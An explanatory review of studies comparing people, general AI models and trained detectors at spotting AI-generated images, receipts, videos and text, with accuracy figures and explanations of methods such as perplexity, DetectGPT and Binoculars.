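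People scored 64.8%. They caught 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures and wrongly flagged 35.8% of real photographs, so their balanced accuracy on that generator was about 56%. The models caught 5.9% and had no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of about 53%. Tan and colleagues call the 48.5% indistinguishable from chance, but a judge is guessing when its detection rate equals its false positive rate, and people's detection rate was higher. Both people and models did a little better than guessing, though neither would be of much use to a court.

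Across all six generators, the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 66% to 79%, so all four did better than people. Their stated confidence also carried information that their verdicts alone did not. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its stated confidence into a score, whose AUC was 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1, 69% for people and 61% for Qwen3-VL. A lower threshold would have caught more forgeries but caused some false alarms.

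Qwen3-VL scored 87.1% on the portrait test and 66.2% on this one. This test had different subjects, used mostly newer generators and gave the model no solved examples, so it's impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the lower score. The other three models are older than Sol and Fable, and no one has shown whether the July 2026 models would also miss 94% of the Gemini pictures.

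GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% of the time at level 7, the maximum, while people became more accurate as their confidence rose. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because six in seven of the images they judged were AI-made, compared with half of those people judged. A model that habitually answers "real" with high confidence will do very badly on such a set, and would do much better on ordinary photographs.

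The four models also tended to fail on the same images. All four missed the same 38.8% of the AI images, whereas independent errors would have produced about 10%. Part of this overlap comes from generators whose images are hard for everyone to detect. Even so, asking a second or third chatbot helps much less than a user might hope. People's errors overlapped less with the models', but each image had only two or three human judgments on average, and the noise from so few judgments makes any overlap look smaller than it is.

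The explanations suggest that people and models attend to different things. GPT-5.1 used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artifacts in 96% of its "real" verdicts, compared with 14% for people. All four models were highly confident that an AI image of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes was real. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way.

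### Receipts and altered documents

People did worst on receipts, the category where Gemini 3 Flash did best. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study of receipts. GPT-4o wrote the text of 935 receipts, and an OpenAI image model turned each into a photograph of creased paper. The researchers mixed these with 300 real receipts and told five models to check the sums, tax, address, goods, dates and look of the picture before deciding whether each receipt was AI-generated.

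| Judge | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 89.2% |
| People (inferred from ratings) | 77.0% | 12.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 54.9% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 54.8% |

The models detected the fake receipts mostly by their arithmetic errors. The image model draws digits as shapes and does not add them up, so the listed prices might total $24.74 while the printed subtotal is $24.99. Claude reported a wrong sum in 97.2% of the AI receipts and Gemini in 85.9%. These figures are the models' own reports, and Grok's 96% is hard to trust because Grok called nine in ten real receipts AI-generated.

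This check is useful, but it relies more on arithmetic than on vision. A short program that reads the prices and adds them up could do the same job, and a forger can defeat it by making sure the sum is correct.

Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how well the models would detect forged receipts if the sums were correct. They discarded every alarm not supported by a visual or factual flaw and recomputed F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are right. Claude's F1 fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. But the models had already seen the wrong sums when they rated everything else, and a model that has found one error may well rate the rest of the receipt more harshly. Some of the factual flaws, such as addresses in "Anytown, USA", are also easy to correct. A convincing test would need receipts with correct sums.

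The table also doesn't show that Claude is better than people at catching fake receipts. The 30 human raters scored only how realistic each receipt looked, from 1 to 5, typically in 14 seconds, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as "AI". They didn't ask the raters to check the arithmetic. When judging only appearance, the raters' scores separated real receipts from fake ones by 1.87 points, compared with 1.38 for Claude's.

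A forger may need to change only part of a receipt, which inpainting does by replacing a small area of the picture with generated pixels that match their surroundings. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study that used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to alter totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 documents. People correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, and AI models were also unreliable. The forgeries seem to be a collection published by Scam AI, which employs the study's corresponding author and sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

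The result is still plausible because almost all of the picture is a genuine photograph, with the right paper, lighting and typeface. A new total may clash with the prices above it, but a new date leaves every sum correct. Similar edits to ordinary photographs are also hard to spot. According to TechSpot, inpainted pictures were among the most convincing fakes in an online quiz run by Microsoft.

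### Starting the model's answer for it

In the receipt study, the researchers used instructions to direct the models' attention. Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images*, found a simpler way, which was to write the first words of the model's reply. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. The researchers asked whether an image was real or AI-generated, began the reply with "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts", and had the model continue from there. At the end they added "Final Answer" and recorded which label the model chose.

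A picture of a strawberry made by the generator Midjourney illustrates the effect. When asked plainly, Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-VL called the picture real and cited its surface texture. With the prefilled opening, the same model described the texture as too smooth and uniform, and answered "AI".

The scores here are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "AI" and "real" answers. On an even mix, a coin toss gets 50%, and always answering "real" gets 33%. On 2,000 pictures from GenImage, half of them real, Qwen2.5-VL scored 44.5% with the plain question, 53.3% when its reply began "Let's think step by step", and 64.8% when it began with the phrase about artifacts. It scored 50.2% when the user asked for the same examination, and 47.3% when told to begin its own reply with the phrase. The method is therefore less useful to someone typing into a chatbot, who can ask for an examination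 but usually can't write the start of the reply.

To find out why it works, Kachwala and colleagues stopped the replies at several points and asked for a verdict. With the plain question, Qwen2.5-VL was more than 85% confident before it had written anything, and the rest of its reply justified that answer. With a prefilled opening, its confidence dropped early and recovered only at the end, while its score rose along the way. They conclude that the prefill delays the decision until the model has described the picture. Llama 3.2 Vision, one of the three models tested, did not fit this pattern. It showed no clear link between confidence and score, and did better with an ordinary request.

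The phrase "the synthesis artifacts" assumes that there are some, so it probably pushes the model towards answering "AI", which could account for part of the gain. If a model labels far too many images "real", lowering its threshold for answering "AI" raises macro F1 even if the model is no better at telling the two kinds of picture apart. Small changes of wording also had large effects. Replacing the original phrase with "Let's examine the flaws" raised the score by 5 points on one collection and lowered it by 21 on another. All three models were also small by current standards, and the method may help a model like Sol less.

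### Why human scores run from 54% to 85%

Whether a model beats people depends a good deal on which human score it is compared with. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified pictures from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments in Microsoft's quiz and were right 62% of the time. The adults in the portrait study scored 85%.

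The generator accounts for much of this. The legal-evidence study shows it most clearly because the same people judged pictures of the same subjects from six generators. Their detection rate ranged from 48.5% to 93.0% across generators.

Scores also depend on how the test images were selected. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran each prompt through Midjourney v7 several times and kept only the most realistic results. The 165 participants scored 54%, and scores for single images ranged from 26% to 87%. This is a sensible test of what a careful deceiver can do, since people who post fakes also choose their best ones, but it is weak evidence about the average AI picture.

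In the portrait study, 78% of the participants were under 40. If the five age groups had been equal in size, the average score would have been about 79%. The participants were also volunteers who had practiced, with feedback, on images from the same two generators used in the test.

Hullman, Groh and colleagues (2025) collected almost 750,000 judgments from 50,444 people. They found that accuracy also depends on viewing time, the complexity of the scene, the kind of flaw and whether someone has selected the images. The effect of time is harder to interpret when people set their own pace. Pavão's participants took about 7 seconds per picture, and slower answers were more accurate. In the legal-evidence study, the slowest fifth of answers were the least accurate, at 60.6% against 72.0% for the fastest, probably because people spent longer on pictures they couldn't decide about.

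Training can help people, partly by making them less suspicious of real images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they correctly accepted 14.2 points more of the real images. The same training might have helped the people who judged legal evidence, who rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts, often because the paper was creased or warped.

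## Video: where AI judges are weakest

Kim and colleagues found that the best general multimodal models now do better than people in their twenties on still portraits. Video is much harder for them. On clips of wars, floods and other crises, the best general model in a 2026 test had a balanced accuracy of about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A video contains hundreds of pictures, movement and often sound, any of which could reveal a fake, but the model never receives most of that evidence.

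### What a model receives when it "watches" a video

In most tests, software picks a few still frames from the clip, shrinks them and passes them to the model in order. It may also label each frame with its time in the clip, and may include the soundtrack.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave each general model 16 frames without sound, shrunk to 256 pixels on the shorter side. For a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second, that is 16 of 240 frames, or one every two thirds of a second. The model can easily miss an error that lasts a quarter of a second, such as a finger merging with a cup. Shrinking a 1280 × 720 frame to this size also discards about seven eighths of its pixels, including much of the fine texture that image detectors rely on. Without sound, the model can't check whether noises match the action,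 such as a bang when a door shuts.

Some models make little use of the order of the frames. *GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether AI-made clips showed particular faults, such as broken movement or objects that interact impossibly. Shuffling or repeating the eight frames changed the models' F1 scores by at most 0.03. Giving them every frame instead of eight helped in two of six comparisons and hurt in the other four. However, all the scores were below 0.4, so they had little room to fall when the frames were shuffled.

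Liang and colleagues found similar evidence with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they asked to score each clip from 0 to 100 for signs of AI in five respects. Its scores for texture and for structure ranked fakes above real clips slightly more often than chance, with AUCs of about 55%. Its scores for change over time and for motion, which depend on comparing frames, were not useful, with AUCs of 44.9% and 48.6%, where chance is 50%.

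### Real crises with invented continuations

To build their test collection, RA-Bench, Liang and colleagues cut public footage of events such as wars, disasters, accidents and political events into short scenes and kept 1,830 real clips, each 3 to 15 seconds long. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro described each clip and turned the description into a prompt. Each of nine generators then continued the scene from that prompt and the clip's first frame. This produced 16,056 fakes. There would have been about 400 more, but some commercial generators refused some of the requests.

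Every fake therefore opens with a real image of a real event, and a forger could do the same with a news photograph. The researchers also saved all clips in the same compression format so that detectors could not tell real clips from fake ones by file type.

Seven trained detectors did about as well as guessing. Their average AUC ranged from 43.9% on clips by the generator Runway to 57.3% on clips by LTX. On older test collections, the same detectors had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6%. Those collections differ in subject matter as well as generators, so the newer generators may not explain the whole gap. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real clips, random flagging would catch 5% of the fakes, and the detectors caught between 2.8% and 7.5% on average, depending on the generator.

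These detectors also look at only a sample of each clip's frames, so they might have missed a brief glitch between them. To test this, the researchers moved half of the frames used by five eight-frame detectors to the moment of greatest change in the clip. The average AUC rose by one point, so a poor choice of frames explains little of the failure.

Generator shift, where a classifier is tested on video from generators it wasn't trained on, explains more. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, trained ten video classifiers on clips from one generator, Open-Sora. Their AUCs were between 89% and 100% on new Open-Sora clips, but between 66% and 84% when averaged over 20 generator settings.

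Most of the general models in RA-Bench did little better, even though they had no such training to mislead them. The table shows how they answered when asked only whether a clip was real or fake. People could also answer "uncertain", which the balanced accuracy counts as wrong.

| Judge | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (20 reviewers) | 60.3% | 22.8% | 66.1% |
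| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.4% | 27.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 18.3% | 8.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 0.8% | 51.8% |

Gemini worked from only 16 small stills, yet came within three points of people who had watched the actual videos. It is still not good enough to rely on. If 100 of 1,000 crisis clips were fake, Gemini would flag about 54 of the fakes and 248 of the real clips, so fewer than one in five of the clips it flagged would be fake. Its balanced accuracy varied with the generator, from 54.3% on Seedance 2.0 to 74.5% on LTX. People also found Seedance 2.0 hardest, catching 40.7% of its clips.

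Five successive reviewers each judged 633 of the fakes to be real. On these fakes and matching real clips, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 61.2% on an ordinary set with the same mix of generators. So the fakes that fool people tend to fool Gemini too. Gemini still flagged about a third of these clips as fake, but it also flagged about a quarter of the matching real ones.

A larger model is not necessarily a better judge. With the plain question, the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% and the largest 53.0%. Newer models may be better. Liang and colleagues ran these tests in June and July 2026, and on portraits OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost six points higher than GPT-5.5.

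### Seeing a difference and deciding what to call it

GPT-5.5 missed more than 95% of the fakes, but it could still distinguish them from real clips to some extent. Liang and colleagues also asked the models to rate how AI-generated each clip looked, from 0 to 100, and then give a verdict. GPT-5.5's ratings had an AUC of 62.1%, close to Gemini's 63.6%, so the two models separated fakes from real clips about equally well. They differed mainly in how readily they called a clip fake. GPT-5.5 gave low ratings to both kinds of clip and, in the same replies, called 96.6% of the fakes real.

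A lower threshold would help less than one might hope. If the ratings of real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = √2 × z(AUC) = √2 × z(62.1%) ≈ 0.44

The best threshold lies halfway between the two curves. Balanced accuracy there is the share of the standard bell curve below d′/2, or about 59%. GPT-5.5 has both a badly placed threshold and a weak signal, and adjusting the threshold fixes only the placement.

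The wording of a request can change how readily a model calls a video fake without making it more accurate. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters flagged 85.2% of the fakes when asked only for a verdict, but 5.5% when asked to score the five respects first. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance both times, at 52.2% and 50.3%, so a reversed answer after rewording is very little evidence about the video.

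The five scores are also less informative than they look, because a reply may reflect one overall impression rather than five separate checks. Gemini gave the same number in all five respects in 55% of its replies, and several Qwen models did so in more than 94%.

### The detector that relied on time labels

Skyra, a multimodal model fine-tuned to detect AI-generated video, has the best scores on RA-Bench. It receives 16 frames, each labeled with its time in the clip. Its two versions had balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 69.5%, higher than Gemini's.

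The first version of Skyra caught 33.8% of the clips that the generator Wan2.2 made at varying lengths, but 96.4% when Wan2.2 used the same prompts and first frames to make clips that were all about five seconds long. The five-second clips might happen to contain more visible faults, or Skyra might be using clip length to identify fakes.

Liang and colleagues settled this by replacing the times with frame numbers, leaving the pictures and their order unchanged. Balanced accuracy fell to 54.4% for one version and 54.9% for the other, which removed about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. Both versions detected slightly more AI-generated clips, but they also wrongly flagged far more real ones. For the first version, the share of real clips wrongly flagged rose from 12.6% to 44.6%.

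Skyra's training data shows how this could happen. The last label was exactly 5.00 seconds for 53.2% of the AI-generated training clips and 4.0% of the real ones. Real footage can be any length, while generators tend to produce clips of standard lengths, so a model that learned to associate "5.00" with fakes would have done well in training without using the images.

Frame numbers were a new format for Skyra, which may explain some of the drop. But the labels clearly mattered. With times shown, the first version's detection rate was 48.6 percentage points higher for fakes ending at exactly 5.00 seconds than for other fakes. With frame numbers on the same pictures, the gap was 1.5 points. The image detectors that learned to recognize JPEG compression had a similar flaw.

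Another detector of this kind, BusterX++, called nearly everything real and caught between 4.1% and 9.1% of the fakes, depending on the generator.

### Real source pictures and social media

A forger can make a fake video harder to detect by giving the generator more real frames. Liang and colleagues used Wan2.2 to make clips from the same prompts in three ways: from text alone, from text plus the real first frame, and from text plus the real first and last frames. The average detection rate across BusterX++ and Skyra's two versions, each with both kinds of label, fell from 70.5% to 42.7% and then to 28.3%. A test that uses only videos made from text may therefore greatly overstate how well these detectors would catch doctored footage of a news event.

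The seven conventional detectors showed no such pattern. Their average AUC on the clips made from text alone was 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually rated those fakes as more real than the real footage. Reversing their verdicts could in principle make them fairly useful on these clips, but it would make them worse on clips from other generators, and users seldom know which generator to expect.

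Sharing a video on social media also damages the evidence of how it was made. The researchers simulated this on clips from 150 real events and their AI continuations by compressing the videos again, halving their width and height, reducing them to eight frames per second and adding a news badge. After all four steps, the fine-tuned models labelled nearly every clip real, and their average detection rate fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

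Halving the width and height of recompressed clips reduced detection the most, from 29.9% of the fakes to 7.9%. The news badge is more troubling because it leaves the rest of the scene intact. Adding it to recompressed clips cut the detection rate from 29.9% to 14.0% and raised the share of real clips that the models labelled as real from 79.1% to 88.5%. The badge therefore made the models more likely to label both fake and real clips as real, even though a logo is no evidence that a clip is genuine.

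The simulation did not include general models such as Gemini, so it can't show how much sharing would affect a chatbot's answer. It does suggest that when a fine-tuned detector labels a clip downloaded from social media "real", the label provides almost no evidence that the clip is real.

### Sound and visible watermarks

People do much better on some kinds of video. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *VideoASMR-Bench* from ASMR videos, which are close-up recordings of quiet sounds such as tapping, brushing and slicing. They collected 1,500 real clips from popular YouTube videos and had generators imitate them. Ten people judged the clips, with sound if the clip had any. The AI judges received eight frames from each clip and the sound.

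People were right 87.5% of the time. Google's Gemini-3-Pro was the best of ten models at 70.6%, followed by Gemini-2.5-Pro at 60.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.8%.

Some of these figures may be wrong. Several of the F1 scores printed for Gemini-3-Pro are identical to those for Gemini-2.5-Pro, apparently by mistake, so accuracy is the safer measure. The human results include an average F1 of 70.3% and an accuracy of 87.5%, but with an even mix of real and fake clips, that accuracy would require an F1 of at least about 85%. Either the mix was uneven or one of the figures is wrong. People may well have beaten the models, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

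A person would easily notice some of the faults. In one clip by OpenAI's generator Sora 2, a tomato keeps its shape after a knife slices it. In another, the knife goes into the hand holding the fruit. Wang and colleagues report that models often failed to catch such errors. A model that receives eight stills may not get one that shows the knife in the hand, though it could notice that the tomato is uncut.

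Including sound raised the models' accuracy by about five percentage points on average for clips by Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, partly because Sora 2 often added human speech where there should have been only the quiet sound of an object. That clue is useful in an ASMR video but wouldn't help with a video of a press conference, where people are expected to speak.

Visible watermarks had a much larger effect. Sora 2 stamps a mark on its videos, and the models had no instructions to look for it. Gemini-2.5-Flash caught 95.8% of one set of Sora 2 clips with the mark and 25.0% without it. Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate fell from 79.2% to 24.7% when the mark was absent. GPT-4o caught very few either way.

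A generator's watermark is reasonable evidence that a video is AI-made, but someone can remove it from a fake or add one to a genuine recording. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) measured how both changes affect ten detectors, mostly trained on AI videos that still carried their watermarks.

Erasing the marks lowered every detector's detection rate by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The rate for the most accurate detector, DuB3D-FF, fell from 78.4% to 69.3%. Erasing a mark means repainting part of the picture, which could itself confuse a detector, so the researchers also repainted unmarked patches of the same size. That changed the results by two points at most, so the missing marks account for most of the loss.

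Adding a false Sora 2 mark to real videos made nine of the ten detectors wrongly flag more of them as AI-generated, although one of these increases was small enough to be due to chance. DuB3D-FF wrongly flagged 22.2% of the marked videos, up from 13.6% without the mark.

These changes are much smaller than Gemini-2.5-Flash's 70-point drop, probably because the trained detectors had also learned other clues and the test included generators with less prominent marks. On Sora 2 videos alone, erasing the mark lowered the detectors' scores by 11 to 14 points.

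### People speaking to a camera

A video of a person talking to a camera offers much less to check than an ASMR clip, which is full of things that touch, break and make noise. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking and made 2,420 fakes with seven generators. Participants, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound.

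People caught 52.6% of the fake clips, which the researchers describe as near chance, but they wrongly flagged only 24.0% of the real ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 64.3%, so the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is too gloomy.

The subtitle is accurate, however, for one generator, LTX 2.3. When it started from a real first frame, people flagged 25.2% of its fakes, almost exactly the rate at which they flagged real clips. Three trained detectors had AUCs between 79.5% and 83.8% on those fakes. The detectors respond to something that people don't see, so it can be worth combining human and machine checks even when neither is very accurate.

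The subject of a video can matter as much as its generator. In both RA-Bench and DF26, Wan2.2 generated videos from real first frames. People caught 67.5% of its crisis clips but only 33.6% of its clips of speakers, though they recognized real clips at similar rates in the two studies. The studies had different participants, but a likely reason for the gap is that a seated speaker barely moves, which gives the generator fewer chances to make a mistake.

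People also don't always err in the same direction. In both of those studies, they called fakes real more often than they called real clips fake. But in *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of historical scenes, films and nature. Participants were right 60% of the time and were biased towards answering "AI".

Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors had AUCs between 75.6% and 94.3% on a newer collection of face swaps and animated faces, but between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26, where the generator creates the whole scene.

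Outdated training data was a large part of the problem. The researchers retrained the best detector on official speeches, using fakes from just one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on the other kinds of clip. Its AUC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on fakes from Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on fakes from Veo 3.1, though it had trained on neither generator. It stayed at about 70% on fakes from Kling 3.0.

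Training on newer videos can improve a detector, but it may also make it worse, depending on which generator produced them. Training on HunyuanVideo raised the average AUC across all generators from 76.0% to 82.3%. Training on Wan2.2 hardly changed it, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it to 72.3%.

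## Text: likelihood tests, trained classifiers and asking a model

Ordinary English prose is now probably the easiest medium to judge, even though a detector has only the words to work with. In a large test from late 2026, the best AI judges caught 97% to 99% of documents that AI had written in full and wrongly flagged no more than one in a thousand human documents. Accuracy falls when AI has only edited a text, when someone has rewritten it to avoid detection, and often when it is not in English.

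### How predictable the words are

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one of the more likely ones. It can also calculate how probable each word in a finished text was, given the words before it. Because models favor probable words, these probabilities are usually higher for AI text than for human text.

Perplexity measures this. For a text of L words,

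log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word. Suppose a text has four words, with probabilities of 50%, 5%, 20% and 2%. Their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. It is as if the model had faced ten equally likely words at every step. If each word had a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2. The simplest detectors of this kind label any text below some perplexity as AI-made.

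This goes wrong when a person writes plainly, because plain prose is predictable too. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compared each text with altered copies of itself. A second model makes small changes to the text, such as replacing a few phrases. The first model then calculates the probability of the original, x, and of each copy, x′, and the detector takes the difference:

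d = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

A model picks words because they are probable, so almost any change to its text makes the text less probable. People don't choose words that way, so changing their text may raise or lower its probability. For example, if an AI text has a log probability of −120 and its altered copies average −135, the difference, d, is 15. If a human text has a log probability of −160 and its altered copies average −161, d is 1. On news articles written by several models, DetectGPT's AUC was more than 10 points higher than that of the best earlier method.

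DetectGPT is slow because it has to score every copy. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this by comparing each word with the alternatives at that point in the original text. DetectGPT also works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which a teacher rarely has. People usually substitute another model, but Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, found that the results depend heavily on the choice of model.

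Another difficulty is that an unusual request produces unusual text. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer will have high perplexity even though a machine wrote it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, correct for this with two similar models, M₁ and M₂:

Binoculars score = log perplexity under M₁ / log cross-perplexity of M₁ and M₂

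Cross-perplexity measures how surprising M₁'s predictions are to M₂, on average. It is high where the context makes the next word hard to predict, so it estimates how surprising any text on that subject would be. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, ordinary subject | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
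| Human, ordinary subject | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| AI, capybara astrophysicist | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.81 |

Judged by perplexity alone, the capybara text looks more human than the human one. The ratio puts it back with the other AI text.

Detectors differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English writers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of them, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%, and a plain likelihood test 99.8%. The likelihood test's threshold was probably badly set, and one calibrated on academic prose might make the test usable. The manuscripts included no AI text, so the study doesn't show whether Binoculars would have caught any.

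### Classifiers trained on labeled text

Developers train text classifiers much as they train image detectors. They often fine-tune an existing language model (Gehring and Paaßen, *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, 2025). The company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, also uses "hard-negative mining": it finds human texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI-written and trains the detector further on them.

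Such a classifier may learn to recognize the style of chatbots rather than machine origin as such. Companies first train a language model to continue text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared detectors on output from before and after that second stage. The two most accurate detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, were also among the most sensitive to the difference. Relying on chatbot style is reasonable because most AI text that people encounter comes from chatbots, but it may fail on a model with a different style. Sandhan and colleagues likewise found that trained classifiers did much worse on kinds of text outside their training data.

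Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, independently tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news, résumés and reviews, and had each of four AI models write a matching set. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the open classifier 95%.

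They then set limits on the false positive rate and measured how much AI text each detector still caught. At a limit of 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the passages by most models. One false alarm among the sample's 1,992 passages would already be 0.05%, so this limit allowed none. GPTZero and Originality.ai did badly at this limit but much better at 1%. The open classifier missed most AI passages even at the loosest limit.

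Short texts were harder to classify. On product and restaurant reviews, which averaged about 80 and 130 words, Pangram flagged up to 0.8% of human passages and missed up to 2% of AI ones. GPTZero flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. These figures slightly understate the errors because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages. Below 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews. At that length, AUC in each detector's worst category fell to 96.3% for Pangram and 77.8% for GPTZero.

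Detectors' accuracy also depends on genre, particularly when a model imitates someone. In July 2026 Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by well-known writers, all from before ChatGPT. It also tested them on passages by three AI models, 297 written from simple requests and 297 in the style of those writers.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitated fiction missed | Imitated science writing missed |
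|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 5% | 29% |

Scientific writing may be harder to classify because its conventions leave people and models less room for individual style. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

The low false positive rates also hold on much larger samples. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common. It is far less useful for non-English text, where it caught 71% of AI text, though the study's open detector caught only 36%.

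Good detectors can still disagree about individual texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human.

### Edited and rewritten text

Some companies sell tools that rewrite AI text to make it look human-written. Jabarian and Imas ran all of their AI passages through one of these tools. Pangram still detected nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

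A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, got a very different result with another rewriting tool. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash revise each of 642 abstracts of academic papers or write a new one from the article. Pangram missed 13.5% to 19.4% of these AI versions, depending on the period the papers came from. After the tool had rewritten them, both Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96%. The researchers didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still meant the same thing, so some may have been useless as abstracts. Detectors and rewriting tools both change often, and neither study shows how today's versions compare. But a "human" verdict is weak evidence that a writer didn't use AI if they had a reason to hide it.

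By contrast, detectors often flag the work of writers who openly use AI for editing. After Gemini revised abstracts without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 64% of those from older papers and 80% of those from recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than disguised cheating. That conclusion depends on what a school allows, because their instructions asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

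### Asking a model directly

Soon after ChatGPT's release, a professor at Texas A&M University gave several students zeroes because ChatGPT had answered that it wrote their papers. ChatGPT has no memory of writing particular texts, so its answers were guesses, and models of that period were bad at guessing whether they had written a text.

In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs gave successive models 50 human and 50 AI passages and asked for a one-word verdict on each. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, GPT-4.1 71%, and the leading models of early 2026 more than 90%. GPT-4's score rose to 85% when it was first given four examples of each kind. n8programs concludes that older models were intelligent enough but that their training data contained too little AI text. This is plausible, but the examples may also have corrected a bias towards one answer.

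Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can measure such a lean. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on social media posts about disasters, compares the probabilities that a model gives to the replies "AI" and "HUMAN":

score = P(AI) / (P(AI) + P(HUMAN))

If the probabilities are 30% and 10%, the score is 0.75. The researcher can then move the threshold, as with any trained detector.

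The most thorough test so far is by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, one at a time, with no examples or web access. Each model listed its observations and then estimated how much of the prose was written by AI. The false positive rates below come from 9,687 English documents written by humans.

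| Judge | Fully AI text caught | AI-edited or AI-rewritten human text caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |

The third column includes very light edits. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. The researchers didn't score Pangram on these documents because it is designed to ignore edits below a certain size.

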